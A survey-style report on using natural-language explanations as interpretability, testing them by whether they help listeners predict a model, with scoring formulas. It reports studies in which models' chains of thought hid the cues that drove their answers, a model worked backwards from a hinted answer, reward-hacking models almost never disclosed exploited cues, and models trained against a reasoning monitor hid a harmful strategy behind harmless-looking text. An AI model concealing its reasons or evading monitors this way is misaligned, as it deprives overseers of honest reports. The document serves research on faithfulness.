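# Natural language as an interpretability method: explanations tested by whether they help others predict a model

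## What it means to explain a model's behaviour in words

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. The network reads the text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. One of these tokens is added to the end of the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence, repeating the process until it produces a stop marker. In an example from *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), the model reads a film review containing the words "we both thought the acting was terrible!" and outputs "negative".

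Suppose someone then asks the model why it chose "negative". The model generates its reply in the same loop, one token at a time. The reply may match how the network sorts reviews, or it may just be the kind of thing people tend to write about a bad review, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

People want explanations of a model so that they can check what they can't test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if it can be explained to people in terms they understand. They argue that people need interpretability when they can't fully specify a problem. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or fully define fairness for a loan model, so people look at the system's reasons as well as its outputs. In this report, the target model is the model being explained, the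 explainer is whatever writes the explanation, and the listener is the person or second model that reads it.

Explanations in words come in three kinds. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes out Pythagoras' theorem, calculates that the long side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. The reasoning can influence the answer because the model has already written it when it answers. A post hoc explanation is written after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer, but it may still correctly describe how the model reached it. The third kind is a description of the target model by a separate model, which relies only on the evidence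 researchers give it, such as the target's inputs and outputs or measurements of its internals.

### Faithful and plausible

The vocabulary for judging such explanations comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason for it, and assumes the model based its prediction on that reason.

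An example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, shows the difference. A target model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly". From this, a listener forms a mental model of the target, a working idea that yields predictions for new questions. Since penguins are birds, the listener expects the target to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it does, the explanation gave the listener accurate information about the target, even though it is false about birds. If the target answers "no", the explanation misled the listener.

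An explanation can also make sense and still mislead people about what the model will do. The same paper gives a real case in which GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are right, so a rater scoring it for good sense would have rated it highly. Yet GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, though its explanation implies "yes".

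Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that people should not rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it is much simpler than the computation it describes, so a critic who searches long enough will find an input where it does not match the computation. They want a scale on which an explanation can be faithful enough for some task or for some range of inputs.

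Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions: the stated steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on those steps, the explanation leaves out no important cause, and the steps are sound reasoning. The fourth fits poorly with the others, as they concede, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful explanation would then include the bad reasoning. Most of the experiments test the third condition, completeness.

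### Learning to explain from human reasons

Early attempts to get explanations from language models trained them on reasons people had written. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) started with an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They hired 6,325 crowd workers to explain why each label was right. For the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", labelled "contradiction", a worker wrote that holding a stick implies using hands, so the person isn't empty-handed.

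The worker was explaining the label before any model had made a decision, so the collection doesn't record why any model does anything. This matters because there was already evidence that models often don't reach their labels the way people do. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair still got 67% of the labels right, because words such as "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A network could predict "contradiction" from the word "sleeping" and then write a plausible, human-sounding reason about the two sentences.

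Camburu and colleagues tested for this danger. They trained a network to write explanations from the second sentence alone. By their own grading, only about 7 of the first 100 explanations were correct, compared with 66 correct labels from a network given the same input. So shallow word patterns are not enough to write good explanations. But this doesn't show that the label and the explanation are based on the same reasons. In their first full model, one component picks the label and another writes an explanation to go with it, so the first can rely on the word "sleeping" regardless of what the second writes.

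Their second design tried to close this gap by making the model write the explanation first and then predicting the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell from about 84% to just under 82%, and the share of correct explanations rose from about 35% to 64%. In this design the label does depend on the explanation. But a network that read only the human explanations could recover the label 96.83% of the time, so the wording usually reveals the label. The part of the model that writes the explanation could still arrive at a label by any process and convey it through the wording.

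WT5 simplified this approach. Narang and colleagues trained a large pre-trained model to respond to inputs prefixed with the word "explain" by giving the label followed by a human-style reason, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Raters then saw the input, label and explanation, and judged whether the explanation supported the label. On the sentence pairs from e-SNLI, they approved 90% of the model's explanations and 78% of the human ones.

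Training rewarded the model for giving reasons that resembled human ones, and the raters checked whether each reason fitted the label. Both are tests of plausibility, and a model could do perfectly on both with explanations that have no connection to how it picks labels. The ratings therefore don't show that the model is better than people at explaining its decisions. Narang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

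### Planted cues

To show that an explanation leaves out the real cause of an answer, a researcher has to know that cause, and usually nobody does. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) solved this problem by introducing a cause themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy dropped by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the position, but gave detailed arguments for whichever option the model chose, even when it was wrong.

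A cue is information that researchers plant to sway an answer, and tests that use cues have since taken a standard form. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ask a question with and without the cue and keep only the cases where the answer changes to the option the cue points to. A second model then judges whether the chain of thought describes the cue's influence. In one example, asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, the model correctly picks Mississippian. When the prompt also says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. Some of its chains of thought mention deferring to the professor, while others simply assert that the Hohokam built temple mounds.

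Chua and Evans studied reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. These models might be more open about what influences them, since the reward for models like DeepSeek-R1 depends mainly on whether the answer is right and much less on how the reasoning reads. With the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of the switched cases, against 7% for the comparable DeepSeek model without that training. The improvement is large but depends heavily on the cue. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 25% when the cue was a black square next to the suggested option, and every model they tested was near zero when the user objected "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?"

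Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with six types of cue on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When the cue had changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains that didn't mention the cue were longer on average than those that did, so a long chain is no sign that the model has disclosed the cue. Training with rewards for correct answers raised disclosure a little and then stopped helping. Disclosure was lowest, below 2%, when reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit the cues for reward.

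Those were two models from early 2025, and later work has found that disclosure rates vary widely between models. Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six types of cue and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact rates are uncertain, because Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results almost 13 percentage points apart. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the reasoning text with the final answer that a user sees. In more than half of the cases where the model had followed the cue, the reasoning mentioned it but the answer did not. In 11.8% of cases, neither mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that all 15 models tested disclosed a preference less often when the prompt only implied it, or when it appeared in a software tool's output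 instead of the user's message.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that tests that count these omissions as unfaithful confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any account in sentences of what a large network does has to leave things out, and the cue may be one of them. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the cue. For one small model and the professor cue, the rate was close to 90% with 16 samples. They also replaced chains of thought that didn't mention the cue with three dots, and in many settings more than a fifth of the answers changed, so the text had some effect on the answers.

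This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", though it applies less well to the black squares and to hints hidden in metadata, where extra attempts barely helped. But a listener normally gets one explanation, not sixteen. Someone told only that the Hohokam built temple mounds will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer when the professor is removed from the prompt. It makes little difference to that listener whether the explanation was unfaithful or just incomplete.

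### Predicting the model

This suggests a different way to test an explanation, which is to have the listener predict what the target model will do and then check the prediction against what it does. The idea goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed two such tests in 2017. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must find a change to the input that would make the model give a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They also made the counterfactual test easier to run at scale by supplying the changed input and asking people only to predict the model's output.

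Simulatability is how well a listener can predict the target's outputs. Researchers can measure it and even train models to increase it. It is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human raters, since the listener never judges whether the explanation is good. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that inferring an explanation is faithful because it predicts the model assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state this assumption because other researchers rely on it, and leave open whether it is true.

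The main alternative is to look inside the network. As a network processes an input, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for features, which are patterns that correspond to something a person can recognise, and trace how the features combine to produce an output. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues that did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the sum 36 + 59. Part of the network computed the addition, and another part behaved like a lookup table, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the model described its method, it gave the one taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup table. This kind of evidence can expose a false explanation without researchers having to plant a cue. It can also catch errors that prediction tests miss, because a listener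 who believed the model's description would still have predicted the answer, 95.

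## The case for treating explanations in words as interpretability

Since a correct prediction can come from a false account of the model, it takes an argument to get from correct predictions to understanding. The argument has five steps:

1. People want interpretability for the cases that testing can't reach.
2. Someone who understands a model well enough for those cases can correctly predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried.
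3. If a listener predicts the model better after reading an explanation, the listener has gained some of that understanding from it.
4. Checking predictions against outputs works the same way whether the explanation is a diagram, a table of numbers or a paragraph.
5. So a paragraph that improves a listener's predictions counts as interpretability.

The steps come from different people, and some of them would stop before the last one.

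### Where the steps come from

Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Peter Hase thinks the best case for interpretability starts from what tests can't catch. Hase, who ran the 2020 simulatability experiments with Bansal, explained why in a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Developers might want to know, for instance, that a model would keep cooperating with people even when harming someone would serve one of its goals slightly better. They can't safely create that situation for real, so they would have to learn how the model would behave from how it reasons.

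In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, Hase (2024) connects this aim to prediction. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not help a person predict when the network will succeed or fail, even though they are in a limited sense a complete explanation of it. Hase wants an accurate causal model of the AI, built from concepts people already have.

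*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) arrives at a similar standard through statistics. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone has questions about it. The questions might concern the network's output on some input, or what would happen if a researcher forced one activation to a certain value. The error of an explanation e is an average over these questions:

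L(e) = E[ D(a(q), s(q)) ]

Here q is a question from the set that matters to the person asking, a(q) is the network's true answer, s(q) is the answer the explanation implies, and D measures how far apart those two answers are. Simulatability is the special case in which every question is "What does the network output on this new input?"

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, built a benchmark around that special case. GPT-4 is the listener and predicts how likely a smaller model is to answer "yes" to a new question, with and without explanations of the smaller model's answers to similar questions. The uplift is how much the explanations improve the listener's predictions. The researchers justify the measure by saying that a totally faithful and complete explanation would, by definition, let a reader predict the model on new inputs, which makes prediction a necessary condition.

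The argument needs the converse of this claim. People can use the claim to reject an explanation that doesn't improve predictions, but not to accept one that does. Mills and colleagues give the example of calculus problems, which the model usually gets right. A written introduction to calculus would improve the listener's predictions even if its writer knew nothing about the model. They avoid this problem by asking only questions that have no objectively right answer.

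They also put the claim about form into practice. The same GPT-4 listener read the model's written reasons, pairs of contrasting questions, and two kinds of numerical score for how much each part of the input mattered, so all four could be compared on one scale. In his thesis, Hase had similarly extended his earlier tests of other explanation methods to explanations that language models write. He reports that these explanations "often do explain a small amount" about the reasoning behind an answer.

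That is a modest finding, and Hase doesn't think people should trust an explanation because it reads well. In the AXRP interview, he says one of the field's main lessons is that models write very plausible explanations that don't describe how they reason. He remembers experts in language processing who, after seeing chatbots explain themselves, thought explainability was almost solved, until further studies showed otherwise. His work supports the view that explanations in words can count as interpretability if they pass a test.

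### What words would add

If measurements of a network's internals can pass the same kind of test, explanations in words need some other advantage. One is that they can describe a model at a higher level. Hase said on the AXRP podcast that tracing computations inside a network feels too low-level to him, and that he isn't sure researchers can work out all the mechanisms of large systems fast enough to keep deployment safe. He would like good higher-level descriptions, such as what a model believes and wants. People already predict each other this way. If Sally wants her eggs and believes they are in the basket, we expect her to look there.

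He sees two traps. Researchers could stay at the low level forever, or they could treat models as so human and rational that they forget how alien they still are. He was talking about how researchers should describe models, but the second trap is probably worse when models describe themselves, since a model that learned to write from people will tend to give the kind of reasons people give.

Words are also easier for non-specialists to use. Someone denied a loan by a model can read a sentence about why, but couldn't interpret a list of activations. Even researchers who find a pattern in a network's activations still have to work out what it means. Hase says they might collect five or ten inputs that activate the pattern strongly and a similar number that don't, then try to guess what the first group has in common. He calls this an art and hardly a science. *Propositional Interpretability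 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that chains of thought avoid some of this trouble because they come "pre-interpreted", already written in sentences.

The last advantage is that a second model can act as the listener, which makes the test automatic. Mills and colleagues note that with only human judges, developers can't even tune an explanation method's settings automatically. Developers can also use an automatic score as a reward in training.

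Earlier attempts at training give reasons for caution. Barez and colleagues report that when Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistent explanations during training, the models often went back to plausible but non-causal explanations on complex problems. They also describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues that based part of the reward on a monitor reading the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the harmful strategy. A simulation score should be harder to raise with good-looking text, because the listener's prediction has to match what the target model then does.

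### Two processes, one behaviour

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that the prediction test assumes models with the same behaviour use the same reasoning process. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network for which this assumption is false. The network has one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if at least one of the units is 1, so it always equals X.

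One explanation of this network is that the output depends on A alone, another that it depends on B alone, and a third that it depends on both. All three predict the output perfectly on both possible inputs, so those predictions can't show which explanation is right. A researcher can find out by intervening on A and B directly. If she sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output is 1, but someone who thinks only B matters will expect 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A in the same way, so only the explanation that names both remains.

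In this example, as a defender of the prediction test could point out, the wrong explanation does no harm to someone who only wants to know the network's output. But it can mislead someone who wants to change the network. An engineer who believed that the output depends only on A might remove A to change it, and B would keep it the same. In large networks too, researchers have disabled components that looked important and seen other components compensate, which they call the hydra effect.

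Unlike the example, language models have far more possible inputs than anyone can try. This partly helps the defender, because two processes that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on unusual ones. The school method of addition and the method Claude 3.5 Haiku actually used might well go wrong on different sums, in which case a listener who believed the wrong account would make wrong predictions. The dead salmon paper shows that, if some available explanation is exactly right, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But a false explanation may survive because researchers never asked the question that would expose it.

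Some people also care about a model's decision process for its own sake. Hase wants to check that AI systems decide in ways that people find reasonable and ethical. Someone rejected by a model may object to the reason it used, even if a better reason would have led to the same rejection every time. Predicting the output can't show which reason the model used. Researchers can add another test, which Hase described on AXRP, where they design a network to reason in a certain way and check whether an explanation method identifies that reasoning. This at least shows how often a method that predicts well also gets the process right.

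### Why not just run the model?

Judging explanations by the predictions they allow can seem pointless, because anyone with a copy of the target model can run it on an input and learn what it does more accurately than any listener could guess.

Running a model gives one answer for one input, and people still have to know which inputs to try. The questions in ALMANACS come from templates with five gaps and fifteen possible phrases for each gap, so a single template allows 759,375 different questions. A computer could run all of them, but nobody can list every ordinary conversation in advance. An explanation such as "the model defers to anyone who claims to be a professor" covers a whole class of inputs, including ones that no tester would have thought of. It is also useful before the model acts, when running it for real could do harm.

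The objection is stronger when it concerns what the listener may receive. Mills and colleagues point out that an explainer could give the listener a copy of the target model's weights. A listener able to run them would predict the model perfectly while understanding very little. They propose denying the listener any access to the target model and looking for a listener that can only use explanations people could read.

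This solution is sensible, but it changes the argument. The form of an explanation now matters, because a reader with human limits has to be able to take it in. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can simulate a model in their heads only if it has a handful of interacting parts. A short paragraph meets this condition much more easily than a diagram of thousands of connections, so the amended argument supports using words, if anything. It supports only short explanations, though, since people couldn't take in ten thousand pages of accurate description any more than they can take in the weights.

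### Concepts without words

An explanation in words has to use concepts that people have, and a network may use different ones. Filan raised this worry in the AXRP interview about TCAV, a method from Google. To find out how a vision model represents stripes, researchers run striped and unstriped images through it and fit a classifier to the activations, which gives them a direction that measures how stripy an image is. But the researchers chose to look for stripes because people have that concept, and the model may not need it.

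Hase answered that TCAV had still taught the field something durable about how models represent things. He agreed that people notice patterns that make sense to them and may miss the ones the model uses. A different collection of striped images can also produce a different direction. He mentioned a more hopeful idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, that models may develop more human-like concepts as they learn to solve harder problems, which would make them easier to translate. Words can also express some fine distinctions. In Hase's example, one combination of neurons represents soccer as a sport and another represents soccer as a political phenomenon.

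The prediction test doesn't assume that the model's concepts translate well into words. If the nearest human word only roughly fits a concept, the listener will make wrong predictions where the two differ, and the score will fall if the test includes such inputs. However, a low score doesn't show what a better word would be. For some behaviour, there may be no explanation in words that passes the test and is short enough that a person would read it.

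### Words with no causal link to the behaviour

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of itself is not an explanation. The model writes this account in the same generation loop as any other text. A real explanation would draw on the activations, weights or training data that produced the output. If the model can't access that information while it writes, its account can't include it. Sarkar calls these accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe, and thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt makes no difference.

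Sarkar illustrates the harm with a New York case in which lawyers submitted a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check the cited cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that he could find them in legal databases.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that, in training, developers judge a chain of thought by the answer it leads to. Following an earlier paper by Šekrst, it argues that people treat text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this. Rewarding right answers teaches a model to write whatever text helps it reach them, which may or may not be an accurate self-report.

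Barez and colleagues make a weaker claim than Sarkar, that a chain of thought isn't enough for explainability unless someone verifies it. In one of their cases, taken from Lindsey and colleagues, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended at 4. When researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it led to 4. Someone reading the derivation would think the arithmetic had produced the answer.

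They also find that many researchers skip the verification. In 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, the methods or safety claims depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medical AI, at 14 of 35 papers. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is an estimate.

Sarkar's argument concerns where an explanation comes from, while the prediction test measures whether it helps a reader predict the model. A separate model could study the target and describe it accurately without access to its internals. Sarkar's argument gives reason to expect little from unchecked self-explanations, but it can't show that a particular explanation contains no information about the model. It also depends on the model having no access to the computation behind its answer, and experiments are needed to find out how far that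 is true.

Sarkar's standard for usefulness is close to Hase's. As Sarkar says, people rarely mention neurons when they explain their own behaviour, and their explanations are still mostly useful. Users need help deciding whether to rely on an output. Barez and colleagues think models need stricter checks than people do. Courts and employers can compare a person's account with documents, and researchers can inspect a model's activations in ways that would be wrong with a person. Training can also push a model to hide its aims. These are all reasons to check explanations, and one way is to compare the predictions people make from them with the model's behaviour.

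How well that check works depends on the inputs. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor who believes the explanation will predict the model well on ordinary patients. For a patient unlike anyone in the training data, the doctor would still expect the model to give the right diagnosis, and it might not. So whether the explanation passes could depend on whether the test includes unusual patients.

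The causal link between a model's written reasoning and its answer is also stronger in some settings than in others. Barez and colleagues discuss recent work suggesting that a model may need its written steps to solve hard tasks, in which case the text is part of the computation. On easy tasks, the text often isn't part of the computation. For example, when Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. And according to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, if a system doesn't already reason through a chain of thought, any chain that people get it to write plays no role in the system.

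### What internal methods have to prove

Methods that look inside the network can also produce false explanations, even though the demand for a causal link might seem to favour them. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had deliberately made the common mistake of running many comparisons without correcting for the ones that would succeed by chance.

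*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They used heat maps of the input, automatic searches for features, and even methods that test causal claims by intervening on the network.

The paper adds experiments of its own, one of them on BERT, an early language model. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read some property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, which would normally suggest that BERT represents sentiment. The paper then repeats the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and computes

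p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the real one. This test could not distinguish any layer of the real BERT from the random copies, likely because the words of a review already reveal much of its sentiment and some of that information remains after passing through random layers. BERT's middle layers did, however, beat the random copies at identifying parts of speech.

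On AXRP, Hase gave another example of a convincing account of a model's internals that failed. A method for tracing facts through a network seemed to show which layer stored each fact. If it did, editing that layer should be the best way to change the fact. Hase's team found no correlation between the layer where the method located a fact and the layer where editing worked best.

This suggests that both kinds of explanation should face the same standard, though it doesn't make words more reliable. The dead salmon paper considers words especially prone to false positives, because people can invent many plausible stories for any behaviour. Applying the standard to words means finding an equivalent of the random network. A simple control is a listener who gets no explanation, but the calculus example shows that a text can improve the listener's predictions without containing anything about the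 target model. A stricter control would give the listener an explanation of some other model and check whether the predictions improve just as much.

The two approaches are also similar because one of the main scores for internal explanations measures prediction. To compute this score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another and check whether the explanation predicts the new output. In terms of the formula above, the score is exactly 1 − L(e). But internal explanations have to predict the effects of changes inside the network, while explanations in words usually only have to predict the effects of changes to the input.

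### What a passing score establishes

A passing score supports the claim that, on inputs like the ones in the test, this listener predicts this model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

A good explanation can fail the test if the listener can't use it. A model's weights, for example, are as faithful and complete as an explanation can be, but they don't help a human reader predict the model. So when an explanation fails, it may be wrong, it may leave out too much, or the listener may have been unable to use it. Mills and colleagues found no method that beat the control on average. They tried to rule out the listener as the cause by checking that GPT-4, which served as the listener, predicted better when they gave it explanations they knew to be true.

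An explanation can pass the prediction test without being faithful, as the network with two copying units shows. It can also pass without being complete, since, as Zaman and Srivastava observe, a chain of thought can contain enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's answer yet omit the cue that influenced that answer.

If an explanation helps others predict a model, that is evidence for the explanation, but the strength of the evidence depends on which false explanations would have helped too. A good score on inputs that closely resemble the ones explained rules out very few of them, so the test is much stronger when it uses inputs on which rival explanations make different predictions.

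Prediction tests also can't cover the inputs that researchers are unable to try, because scoring a prediction requires running the model on that input. Those inputs are why people wanted interpretability in the first place. Mills and colleagues get a little closer to them by using test questions with phrases that never appear in the examples the listener has seen. Beyond that, people have to assume that a listener who has been right about the inputs researchers could try will also be right about the rest.

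## How a simulation test is run and scored

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran simulation tests on 18 target models, using records of patients, employees and bank customers among others. With a heart disease record, one test goes like this:

1. The target model reads the original input, a short description of a patient. He is a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that isn't angina, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure.
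2. The target predicts whether he has heart disease, and explains its answer.
3. The researchers pick a counterfactual input. Here it is another patient from the same collection, who differs in one or two respects, such as age.
4. The listener reads the first description, the target's answer, the explanation and the second description, then predicts what the target will answer for the second patient.
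5. The researchers run the target on the second patient and compare its answer with the prediction.

The score does not depend on the patients' real diagnoses. If the target changes its answer when only the age is different, then age affected the answer, and the explanation of the first answer should have mentioned it. A listener who read an explanation that mentioned only chest pain would expect the same answer both times.

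### When the listener can't tell

Most explanations have nothing to say about most inputs, so a test needs a rule for when the listener should make a prediction at all. Chen and colleagues built this into their formal version of the test. The target gives an answer o(x) to an input x, along with an explanation e. After reading all three, the listener has a mental model h, which they define as a function:

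h : X → O ∪ {⊥}

X is the set of possible inputs, and O is the set of possible answers. For a new input x', h(x') is the answer the listener expects, or ⊥ if the listener cannot tell.

Annotators sometimes disagree about whether an explanation lets them predict the model's answer to a new question. In one of the paper's examples, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" from this, since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

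To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues told annotators to predict an answer only if it followed from the original question, answer and explanation taken together. Annotators could fill gaps with common sense, but had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant. Given the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks", they should predict that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, but given "omnivores can eat meat", they should conclude that they can't tell whether it will.

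This rule can be unfair to the target. If the target doesn't believe that pigs are omnivores, it can answer that pigs don't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation, but the test will still count a mismatch. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking the target's background knowledge for every question would take too long. The choice is also reasonable if the aim is to help people, since a human reader would have made the same wrong prediction.

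Write C* for the set of counterfactual inputs on which the listener makes a prediction. Simulation precision is the share of those predictions that are right:

precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[h(x') = o(x')], summed over all x' in C*

The term 1[...] equals 1 when the prediction matches the target's answer and 0 otherwise. If a listener reads ten questions, can't predict the target's answer to four, and correctly predicts five of the other six, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

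An explanation could get high precision by being very narrow. "Muslims do not consume pork" helps a listener with fewer questions than "humans do not consume meat" does. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure simulation generality, which is higher when the questions the listener can predict are more varied:

generality = 1 − average of α(x', x'') over all pairs of different inputs in C*

Here α is the similarity between two questions. They measured it in three ways, including the share of words the questions have in common and how close their numerical representations are. Generality doesn't measure how many of people's actual questions the explanation will cover, and it depends partly on how varied the test questions were to begin with. It also didn't correlate with precision in their experiments, so neither score can replace the other.

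They checked that precision could separate good explanations from bad ones by forcing models to justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, below the 50% that listeners would be expected to get by guessing on these yes/no questions.

### Predicting twice

A precision of 80% doesn't show how much an explanation helped unless we also know how well the listener would have predicted without it. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, listeners who saw no explanation predicted between 64% and 75% of answers correctly, depending on the target. They could often guess from the target's first answer or from what a sensible model would say.

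The two-phase design measures this starting point. In Phase 1 the listener predicts without the explanation, and in Phase 2 with it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, write the design as two equations, which in the notation above are:

Phase 1: prediction = P(x, o(x), x')
Phase 2: prediction = P(x, o(x), e, x')

P is the listener, and the only difference between the phases is the explanation e. The uplift is Phase 2 accuracy minus Phase 1 accuracy. The listener sees the target's original answer in both phases, so an explanation gets no credit for merely repeating it.

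Raw uplift is hard to compare between tests, because a listener who starts at 95% can gain at most five points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest gain possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

Acc_with and Acc_without are the listener's accuracy with and without the explanation, averaged over several listeners. An NSG of 0.3 means the explanations removed 30% of the listener's errors, after subtracting any new errors they caused. A score of 1 means every prediction was right, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the listener less accurate. When Acc_without is close to 1, the denominator is tiny, so a few lucky guesses can change the score a lot.

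A score of 1 usually cannot be reached, because a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Mayne and colleagues ran two of their targets many times on each question, then calculated how well a listener would do if it always predicted the target's most common answer. Even this ideal listener would reach an NSG of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B.

The score also depends on which model acts as the listener. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's, tested on a smaller sample, from 79.4% to 84.2%. Normalising these gains of 11.9 and 4.8 points gives about 34% and 23%, which narrows the relative difference but doesn't remove it. The five listeners largely agreed on which targets explained themselves better. Their rankings of the 18 targets had a concordance of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. A ranking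 of models by NSG is therefore more trustworthy than any single NSG value.

Comparison with a baseline doesn't show why an explanation helped. Without explanations, the listeners in this study too often expected the target to change its answer. When the target had kept its answer, they predicted a different one in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Mayne and colleagues interpret this drop as explanations correcting a bias in the listener. But a text that only argued strongly for the first answer might also make a listener expect that answer again, without conveying anything about how the target decides.

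One way to check is to use the stricter control suggested earlier, an explanation from a different model. Hong and Roth tried this with chains of thought from three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading Llama-3-8B's chain of thought improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So most of the benefit came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model, and a smaller part was specific to Llama.

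### Leakage

Leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the model's answer without conveying how the model decides. It is most serious when the listener has to predict the same answer that the explanation is about, as in the tests in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). One test question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The model's explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A listener can pick out the model's answer from that sentence without learning why the model preferred it to "passing out".

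Hase and colleagues want to keep leakage from being mistaken for understanding, but they don't consider it a fault in itself, since good explanations often mention the answer. They estimate that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on these commonsense questions and about 97% on e-SNLI, the collection of explained sentence pairs.

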